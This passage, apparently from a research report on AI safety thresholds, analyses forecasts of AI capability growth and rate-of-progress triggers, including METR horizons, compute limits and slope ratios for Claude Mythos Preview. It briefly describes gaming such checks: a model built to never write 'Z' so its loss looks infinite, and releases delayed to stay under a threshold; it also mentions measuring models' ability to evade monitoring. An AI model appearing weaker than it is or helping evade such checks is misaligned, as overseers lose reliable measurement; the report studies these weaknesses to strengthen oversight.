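The reanalysis also claims that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, but on 99% of the easier half of tasks of that length and 17% of the harder half. Its overall success rate is only 58%, so it would need shorter tasks to reach 80%. At a 50% success rate, the easy and hard tasks balance out, so the horizon isn't overstated.

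METR reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reanalysis gives 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for a random task.

METR's researcher replied that METR fits its curve to every attempt at tasks of a given length, including the hard ones, so the curve already reflects much of the variation. The author admitted to having misdescribed this part of METR's method, but still doubted that METR's figure corresponds to a random task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken errors in the human times for differences in difficulty, because it included tasks whose times were estimated rather than measured. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times.

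The tenfold figure is therefore doubtful, but the definition of an 80% horizon still matters. In the reanalysis, defining the horizon by a random task instead of an average one delays the crossing of a one-month threshold by 11 months on the quadratic curve and 20 months on the linear one.

### The case for an S-curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that levelling off deserves as much attention as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point, after which growth in hours per month slows, was June 6, 2025, eight months before they published. METR had reported that the inflection point of an S-curve would be far in the future.

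The S-curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues measured the error in raw time, while METR fits the logarithm of time. In raw time, a 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon counts 1,600 times as much as a 10% miss on a 4-minute horizon. A few recent models therefore largely determine the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and present their curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

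They also fitted a more complex formula, which separates the abilities of the base model from the gains that come from training it to reason:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that when total capability is the product of several such technologies, it keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off, though growth slows as each earlier one levels off. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning ability would pass its own in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough.

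Later models contradict the simple S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date with a horizon of 137 minutes, so the ceiling can be at most about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours the month the paper appeared, and even METR's lowest alternative estimate for it, 5 hours 20 minutes, is above that ceiling.

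The two-part forecast has also been too low so far. A seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5 gives about 10 hours for November 2026, and the two-part curve was supposed to be flattening by then. The measured figure was about four times as high. The change of test suite makes the comparison rough, but it probably doesn't explain all of a fourfold difference.

The assumption that base models had stopped improving looked reasonable at the time. OpenAI has since published its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onward. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining has not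 levelled off. Ge and colleagues could reply that this was the new breakthrough their forecast allowed for, but a forecast with that exception does little to help a developer decide when to prepare.

### Scaling laws and two-step forecasts

If training computation grows at a constant rate, a trend over time and a trend over the logarithm of computation look the same. They differ only when that rate changes. Forecasting from computation has a stronger basis than extending a line through release dates, because researchers can train small models with different amounts of computation and measure the effect.

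A scaling law describes the result. A common form is:

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*C* is the training computation, *A* and α are constants, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A two-step forecast uses this law to predict a larger model's loss, then uses the relation between loss and test scores in existing models to predict the larger model's score on a task.

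A small error in predicted loss can become a large error in predicted accuracy. Suppose *E* is 1.5, α is 0.05 and today's model has a loss of 2.00. With ten times the computation, the predicted loss is about 1.95. Suppose also that accuracy on some dangerous task follows an S-curve in loss, with 10% at today's loss and 50% at the predicted one. If the predicted loss is wrong by 0.01, or half a percent, accuracy will be about 40% or 60% instead. The developer would then need about 1.6 times more or less computation than it expected to reach 50%. If training computation triples every year, the model would reach 50% about five months earlier or later than predicted.

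The second step can also fail completely if scores stay at chance until the loss falls below a certain point, as Du and colleagues found on exam questions. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on that OpenAI model, also distinguishes the loss, which scaling laws predict well, from how good people find the model, which has no straightforward relation to the loss.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining has made the relation looser still. In this stage, a model improves by attempting problems and getting feedback on its answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) compares the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's own version of Epoch's index:

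| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, so a forecast from loss alone would have put it first, but it ranks third.

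### A forecast that came due

Forecasters can back-test a method by using only older models' results to predict the known results of newer ones. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) back-tested six methods on 38 language models from a public leaderboard. Some methods predicted scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as an Elo rating from human votes, and then converted it into a score on the test of interest.

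The researchers then used release dates to predict Elo ratings, and Elo ratings to predict scores on three tests of AI agents: SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research). They made separate forecasts for agents with basic software around the model and for agents with optimised tools and prompts. They predicted that at the start of 2026, agents with basic software would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%.

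In November 2025 Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast for the best agents was about 6 points too high. That is a good result for a forecast made nearly a year ahead, especially since the researchers had thought it might be too low because they left out gains from letting models reason for longer. For setting thresholds, the 33-point gap between their two forecasts matters more than the 6-point error. A developer with an alert threshold of 70% would expect to cross it before 2026 with optimised agents and later with basic ones.

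### If computation grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to time horizons if companies could not keep increasing their computing power at the past rate. In their model, the horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use computation, so a slowdown reduces progress twice. Because computation and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional:

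future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

If horizons double every four months and the growth rate of computation halves, each doubling will take eight months.

The effect of a slowdown depends on how far away the threshold is. Suppose the slowdown begins in a year and lengthens the doubling time from four months to eight. A company three doublings from a threshold crosses it in 12 months, before the slowdown has any effect. If it is nine doublings away, the first three take 12 months and the other six take 48, so it crosses in 60 months instead of 36.

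Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about the past rate until 2028 and then slows. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years, because more of the growth in the horizon would come after the slowdown.

As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. The log of the horizon rose almost linearly with the log of compute, and one common slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. The researchers do not consider this evidence decisive. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they had to infer many of the horizons from other benchmarks.

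Faster progress since then has weakened the forecast for a one-month horizon. At the pace of November 2026, models would reach one working month at 50% success in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown. The forecast also assumes that computation, not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress, so automated researchers could not cause a runaway acceleration by themselves. A developer therefore cannot use the forecast to judge how soon it will cross a threshold for automated research, because that threshold is meant to catch the possibility of such an acceleration.

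To slow AI development, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies move computing power from capabilities research to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI causes a runaway acceleration of AI research.

### Anthropic's alternative to a limit on loss

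Pretraining loss became a candidate for a threshold in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss curve and proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own curve and explaining why loss is not enough.

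Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to oaoage's summary, it has three drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change it through how they set up training or format the test. And capping it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet illustrate the first drawback, with nearly the same loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

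Anthropic instead proposes measuring general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. It plans to share data with OpenAI and others. These measures cover more of what safety frameworks address than loss does, but someone would still have to decide what to do when their results conflict.

Pretraining loss and the ECI already give different results on whether progress has recently accelerated. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ECI shows no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), which reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they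 use longer outputs. A threshold that triggers when the rate of improvement doubles would have been exceeded by a wide margin on loss but would have detected no new acceleration on the ECI.

The jump in loss may also be a one-time event. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and extra computation at once. If so, the steep slope is weak evidence about the next few years.

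Comparing companies is harder still because each measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the levels. A developer could also get around a limit on loss by manipulating the measurement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss is infinite and it would pass as extremely weak. They expect auditors to catch anything so crude, and they still support a limit. They would prefer to combine it with limits on algorithmic progress, because otherwise companies could store up better algorithms and advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

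### What better algorithms do to compute thresholds

Anthropic's data also weaken the case for thresholds based on training compute. Kaplan reports that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than the 10²⁶ operations widely used as a threshold in AI regulation, and many took considerably fewer. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded 10²⁶.

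Better algorithms let developers build the same capability with less computation each year, so a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant for. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in 22 months.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers tenfold, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs, though it expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also wants regulation to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. If efficiency keeps improving at the same pace, regulators would have to lower the threshold tenfold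 again after another 22 months.

Adjusting for better algorithms, as the effective-compute rules in early safety frameworks did, solves only part of the problem, because no single conversion rate holds at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how the same innovation might save 10% in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and make one of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year, well below the estimate of 3.5-fold. At that slower rate, the capability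 that needs 10²⁶ operations today would take 43 months to come within reach of a 10²⁵ run, almost twice as long as at the 3.5-fold rate.

Computation still matters for the pace of research. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource", since researchers need it to test new algorithms. But a company can run thousands of experiments without any of them exceeding a compute threshold that applies to a single training run. Its total spending on research computation would be a better early sign of faster progress, but regulators would need the company to disclose it.

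## Choosing the baseline period for a rate threshold

Whether a company has crossed a rate threshold depends on the slope ratio, which is the recent rate of improvement divided by the baseline rate. The choice of which past models represent normal progress can therefore decide the outcome by itself. Using models up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that progress ran at 8.3 index points a year before a break in 2024 and 15.5 afterwards. With the earlier period as the baseline, progress counts as doubled at 16.6 points a year, only 7% above the pace at the end of 2025, compared with 31 points a year if the later period is the baseline.

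### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, introduced the slope ratio to track the company's own pace. Anthropic first scored its models on the AECI, its version of Epoch's index, using about 300 models from various companies and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It kept the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model and dropped every model that did not beat all its predecessors. For each of three breakpoints, set at the three models before Mythos Preview, it fitted one straight line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to those after, then divided the second slope by the first.

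The ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page that summarises the card, lists the result for each breakpoint:

| Old trend ends at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not given | not given | about 2.0 |

Anthropic's threshold was a doubled rate of progress, so the same scores put the company far past it, just short of it or almost exactly on it, depending on the baseline period. Anthropic had meant the measure mainly to rule out a speedup from AI, since AI could hardly have been speeding up progress if the trend had not bent. With these ratios it could not rule out a doubling, so it relied on other evidence, most importantly that in daily use the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research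 scientists and engineers. Anthropic also attributed the jump to human research.

The fits rest on very few models. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the recent line is based on only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and two points are too few to tell whether progress has sped up or jumped once. The score for Mythos Preview is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. In June, Anthropic gave the model a score of 158.9 with a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8. The width of that interval equals almost half a year of progress at the old pace.

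Even that interval is probably too narrow. Anthropic calculated it by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Because these samples overlap heavily, the procedure gives a spread about half as wide as the ordinary sampling error for a plain average, and probably does something similar for the index. It also can't detect a bias that runs through the whole collection of benchmarks. Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable set could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

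Anthropic ran two further checks. It removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio stayed similar. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. If most of them did, a ratio of 1.86 would mean little. The card gives no figures for either check. Its methods section mentions the "relative stability" of the ratio, but its conclusion says that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and the method.

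### Why the breakpoint matters so much

Much of the spread between 1.86 and 4.3 comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a new model is *m* months ahead of the old trend, meaning that the old line would have reached its score *m* months later. Suppose also that the breakpoint lies *w* months back and that the model there was exactly on the line. In *w* months the company has made *w* + *m* months of normal progress, so:

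slope ratio = (*w* + *m*) / *w* = 1 + *m*/*w*

The same jump in capability can look like a roughly fourfold or twofold acceleration, depending on how much time it is spread over. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line for its earlier frontier models. That line rose by about 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it. If the earlier models are assumed to fall exactly on the line, progress since Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, was 3.6 times as fast as the trend. The ratio falls to 2.2 when measured from Opus 4.5, released 4.4 months before, and to 1.8 from Sonnet 4.5, released 6.2 months before. Anthropic's own ratios differ somewhat because its models scatter around the line, but the main effect is the same.

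The formula also distinguishes a jump from a lasting acceleration. After a jump, later models improve at the old pace, so *m* stays at five months while *w* grows. Measured from Opus 4.6, the ratio would fall below 2 in July 2026 and reach 1.4 by the following February. A company could cross a twofold threshold in April and be back under it in July, even though no model had become worse. If the rate of progress had doubled, *m* would grow by a month every month and the ratio would stay above 2.

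### A common threshold of five times the trend

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes one rate threshold that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could share. A model would meet it by making AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Both figures come from OpenAI's Critical threshold, with "several months" read as three.

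On that reading, OpenAI and Anthropic require the same amount of extra progress. A doubled rate brings 24 months of progress in a year, and a fivefold rate brings 15 months in three months, so both put a company 12 months ahead of trend. OpenAI's version requires this in a quarter of the time, so Anterola and colleagues treat it as the minimum that all three companies have implicitly accepted. Google DeepMind's wording is also consistent with that minimum, because it doesn't specify how much acceleration is "substantial".

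The proposed test compares a company's latest frontier model with an earlier one:

*r* = (*C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋ₖ) / (*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋ₖ)

*C* is a capability score, *t* is a release date, and *k* is the number of frontier models to count back. The company has crossed the threshold if the rate *r* is at least five times the baseline rate, *r*₀, and the two models are at least three months apart. When a company releases models often, the evaluator counts back further until the gap is at least three months.

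For Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues skipped Opus 4.6, which was only 61 days older, and used Opus 4.5. They read the scores off Anthropic's chart, so the figures are approximate:

| Period | Points gained | Days | Points a year | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
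| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

Both ratios exceed a twofold threshold but fall short of a fivefold one. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175, instead of 161, to cross the proposed threshold. The error bar on its score does not change this, since the first ratio would be about 2.2 if the true score were at the bottom of the interval and about 3.3 if it were at the top.

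The last row covers the same two models as Anthropic's ratio of 4.28. The baselines are nearly equal, so most of the difference comes from how the recent slope was drawn. Anterola and colleagues drew a straight line between two scores, while a fitted line need not pass through either.

A fivefold threshold is less sensitive to such choices, because every estimate for Mythos Preview falls on the same side of it, but it also triggers later. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay and describe their proposal as a minimum standard that companies are free to tighten. They also acknowledge that the test, like other rate thresholds, is retrospective.

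### Baselines that stay put and baselines that move

Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed baseline period, and a simple example shows why. Suppose progress speeds up by 20% every year. Against a fixed first year, the ratio after *t* years is 1.2ᵗ, which reaches 2 when:

*t* = ln 2 / ln 1.2 = 3.8 years

Now suppose the company always compares this year with last year. The ratio is 1.2 every time, so the threshold is never triggered. After ten years, progress is six times as fast as at the start, but the measured acceleration is still 20%.

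Averaging over a longer period helps only partly. A baseline that averages the previous three years gives a constant ratio of 1.4, and one that averages the previous five gives 1.7. Averaging the previous eight gives 2.1, which triggers the alarm immediately and permanently. Under smooth acceleration, the ratio to a moving baseline doesn't change over time, so the length of the baseline determines whether the threshold is crossed.

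| Baseline, if progress speeds up 20% a year | Ratio after 1 year | Ratio after 4 years | Ratio after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed first year | 1.2 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Previous year | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A fixed baseline goes out of date. If more staff and more chips speed up progress a little each year, the ratio will eventually reach 2 without any help from AI. For the baseline years, Anterola and colleagues consider both 2018–2024, from Anthropic's older policies, and 2024 alone, from OpenAI's framework. The longer period gives a more precise slope but probably a lower one, because progress sped up during it. A lower baseline makes the threshold easier to reach.

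Anthropic's current policy has a baseline that can rise but not fall, because it includes the fastest extended rate seen without significant AI contributions. If Anthropic attributes a fast period of at least three model generations to human research, that period becomes the new baseline. If the 28.8 points a year measured from Opus 4.5 had lasted long enough to qualify, the twofold threshold would have risen from about 31 points a year to about 58. The higher threshold makes sense if human research caused the faster progress, but if that attribution was wrong, the mistake would also make the next alarm harder to trigger.

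Even with a fixed baseline, the choice of scale alone can trigger a rate threshold. Suppose time horizons double every seven months, the long-run pace that METR measured, and a developer counts progress in hours. Horizons then grow by a factor of 2^(12/7) = 3.3 each year. A model family that starts at 1 hour gains 2.3 hours in the first year and 7.5 in the second, so the slope ratio is 3.3, and it stays at 3.3 in the following year. A trigger set at twice the previous year's slope would therefore fire every year, although the trend has not changed.

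Whether the threshold is triggered also depends on the length of the periods compared. With a seven-month doubling time, comparing progress in one six-month period with progress in the previous one gives a ratio of 2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8, which is below the threshold of 2. Any period longer than the doubling time gives a ratio above 2. Measuring progress in doublings, or in the logarithm of hours, fixes this because steady exponential growth then gives a ratio of 1 whatever the period. Anterola and colleagues include the same correction for any score that grows exponentially.

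### Which date a model gets

The slope of a capability trend is the gain divided by the time between releases, and companies choose when to release. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reads Anthropic's chart as showing about six months of progress in two months, or in three if full release is assumed to come a month later. That extra month reduces the speed-up from threefold to twofold.

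Mythos Preview could reasonably carry several dates. Anthropic made an early version available inside the company on February 24 and announced the model on April 7, but only selected partners got access. The public first got a model of that class in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The next table keeps the scores and the baseline used by Anterola and colleagues and changes only the date:

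| Date given to Mythos Preview | Days since Opus 4.5 | Points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 (first internal use) | 92 | 63.5 | 3.9 |
| April 7 (announcement) | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| May 7 (one month later) | 164 | 35.6 | 2.2 |
| July 7 (three months later) | 225 | 26.0 | 1.6 |

A delay of a little over six weeks would have brought the ratio below 2. The February row overstates the pace somewhat because it compares an internal date for one model with a public date for the other. A fair comparison needs the same kind of date for every model.

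Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available internally, but companies do not always publish it. They warn that a company could hold back a release to stay under the threshold, and suggest external audits in that case. Holding back a model works only temporarily, though, because the next one will then follow after a shorter gap, and its slope will look steeper unless the company delays it too.

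Innocent differences in timing have the same effect. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its other models. If so, the slope would have been steeper with consistent dates.

Measuring a model's distance from the old trend line reduces this problem. A one-month delay shortens the model's lead over the trend by one month, whether the comparison period is two months or twelve. The slope ratio changes much more when the period is short. By the formula above, a model five months ahead of trend after two months has a ratio of 3.5. If the company releases it a month later, it is four months ahead after three months, and the ratio is 2.3.

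### What later models did to the bend

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. It scored about 1 point above the old trend line, which is within the normal scatter, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. Because Opus 4.7 did not beat Mythos Preview, it was not a frontier model and the slope ratio did not change.

In May, Anthropic also left the ratios unchanged after scoring Claude Opus 4.8 at 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. It based the score on only 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for previous launches. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, says the model did not advance the frontier either.

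Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was the first real test. Anthropic gave it a score of 161.3 (interval 157.3 to 165.4) and added it to the analysis as a new frontier point. Its score was about as far above the pre-Mythos line as Mythos Preview's had been. Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued, "simply shifted up" by one jump, and that this was inconsistent with self-reinforcing acceleration.

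The scores fit that reading. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points above Mythos Preview after about two months, or roughly 14 points a year, which is close to the old rate. But over two months, a new model should gain about 2.3 points at the old rate and about 4.5 at a doubled rate, a small difference compared with intervals that are 7 or 8 points wide. The June result is strong evidence against the steepest April estimate, 67 points a year, which would have meant a gain of 11 points, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the rate doubled.

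The card does not report a new slope ratio for Mythos 5, but a rough calculation from the published scores suggests that the ratio would still have depended on the choice of breakpoint. If the old trend ends at Opus 4.6, the ratio is a little over 2. If it ends at Mythos Preview, the baseline includes the jump and rises to about 18 points a year, and the ratio falls to about 0.8. Anthropic's April method always puts the breakpoints at the last three models, so it would have used both breakpoints. Such a method absorbs each jump into the baseline after a few releases.

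In July, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5 at 162.1, with an interval of 158.0 to 167.3. This was nominally its highest score so far, but Anthropic treated the model as a non-frontier point because its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. The ratios therefore stayed unchanged again. This rule is hard to reconcile with the treatment of Mythos 5, whose interval also overlapped heavily with its predecessor's. Including Opus 5 would probably have flattened the recent slope slightly rather than revealed an acceleration, since it added less than a point to the previous high. The exclusion shows that deciding which models count as frontier takes judgment when the error bars are wide.

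Opus 5's score also makes it less likely that the doubled rate of progress continued. Opus 5 came about three months after Mythos Preview and scored only 3 points higher, whereas the doubled rate would have produced a gain of about 7 points. Anthropic did not interpret the score as a further change in slope, but called the picture "not conclusive".

Anthropic's August risk report also covered a model that the company uses only internally. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, this "Model 2" was 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the improvement, because Anthropic may not have given an internal model all the general skills that the benchmarks reward. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%. Scores on that test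 fell in June and then rose sharply, whereas the AECI rose steadily over the same three models.

### Whose trend bent

Outside analysts have mostly attributed the April jump to causes other than a lasting acceleration. Todd points out that one data point should barely change the best estimate of a trend, and that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and may have just caught up. The jump may also have come from an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Such a run brings progress forward, but the company cannot increase its computing power at that rate every time. Todd finds these explanations more plausible than a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, but does not rule out such a loop.

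The catch-up explanation depends on comparing Anthropic with the whole industry rather than with its own earlier models. Todd cites outside estimates that place Mythos Preview on the trend line of Epoch's public index. A commenter on Todd's post notes that these estimates are not independent measurements, because they are Anthropic's own scores converted to the public scale. The same data therefore show a bend when compared with earlier Claude models but not when compared with the best models from all companies.

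Epoch's later scores support the catch-up explanation. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and at 14 points a year the frontier should have reached about 162 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, scored 162.5 that month, so an industry-wide baseline would have shown nothing unusual. Still, a company can speed up its own research while catching up. For a threshold about automated research inside one company, that company's own trend is more relevant, which is why Anterola and colleagues use it. They mention the industry frontier as an alternative.

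The size explanation supports a narrower baseline, in which evaluators compare Opus models only with other Opus models. Mowshowitz argues that Opus 4.7 fell almost exactly on the old trend line because it lacked the extra size of Mythos Preview, and that the gap between the two models shows roughly how much the extra size contributed. The Opus-only comparison showed no bend until May.

Then Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the trend. It scored 6.6 points more than Opus 4.8 had about two months earlier, slightly more than the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview had exceeded the old line. The two Opus scores come from different sets of benchmarks, so the exact gain is uncertain. But an evaluator who tracked only Opus models would have dated the bend to July instead of April and measured a slope of around 40 points a year, nearly three times the old rate.

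## Estimating progress without AI assistance

To apply its rate threshold, Anthropic has to compare the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to its research. Nobody can observe the second pace, because Anthropic's researchers used Claude throughout the recent acceleration.

Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year on some index and now improve by 20. If they would still be improving by 10 without AI assistance, AI has doubled the rate. If extra staff and good ideas would have raised the rate to 15 anyway, AI has raised it by only a third. To estimate AI's contribution, analysts can start from the hours AI saves researchers and work forward to overall progress, or they can start from the measured trend and subtract the effects of every other cause.

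### From saved hours to faster progress

Much of the time AI saves on individual tasks does not lead to faster progress. The table shows how much overall progress would speed up if AI made coding eight times as fast and coding had previously taken up half of researchers' time. It uses Cotra's assumption that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally.

| Stage | Assumption | Calculation | Speed-up |
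|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | AI helps only with coding | – | 8 |
| Researcher output | The other half of the work takes as long as before | 1 / (0.5/8 + 0.5) | 1.78 |
| Algorithmic progress | Computing power for experiments grows no faster than before | √1.78 | 1.33 |
| Overall progress | Algorithms supply half of capability growth | (1 + 1.33) / 2 | 1.17 |

An eightfold gain in coding speed raises the pace of progress by 17%. Even if coding took no time, researcher output would only double and overall progress would speed up by 21%.

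The last stage may be too pessimistic, since Kaplan wrote in December that algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. If algorithms account for four fifths of that growth, the same coding gain speeds up overall progress by 27%. But Cotra notes that faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at the higher rate. Cotra thinks researchers may now need to work about ten times as fast to sustain a doubled rate of progress, compared with four to nine times as fast when the doubling began.

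### Why Anthropic did not credit AI with the Mythos jump

In April 2026, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's lead over the old trend to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It gave four reasons, some of which outsiders can check far more fully than others.

The most direct evidence came from interviews with staff about the source of the gains. Outsiders cannot check what the staff said, and the staff may not have known themselves. AI helps with code and analysis across thousands of small tasks, so a researcher can honestly credit an idea to a person without knowing how much later it would have come without AI.

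Anthropic also pointed out that the measure is backward-looking. Mythos Preview can have contributed little to the research behind its own score, since staff had used it for only six weeks when the company announced it, as anyone can verify from the dates. But earlier Claude models were available during that research, so the argument rules out a large contribution only from Mythos Preview. A backward-looking trend also could not yet show how much Mythos Preview would speed up later work.

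The third reason was that staff reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity, which Anthropic took to mean that progress was less than twice as fast. Outsiders can check this conversion but not the survey itself. Under the assumptions in the table, four times the labour doubles algorithmic progress and makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast. If algorithms supply four fifths of capability growth, overall progress is 1.8 times as fast. Both results are consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, though the second is close to two.

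Finally, when Anthropic looked into early claims about the model's contributions to research, some of the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. Outsiders have no access to those claims either. Anthropic's findings are a good reason to distrust enthusiastic anecdotes, but they don't set an upper limit on AI's contribution, because checking a few spectacular claims would miss many modest gains.

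METR's later investigation partly supports Anthropic. It found that factors other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, when much of the research behind Mythos Preview must have taken place.

### The right conclusion on inadequate evidence

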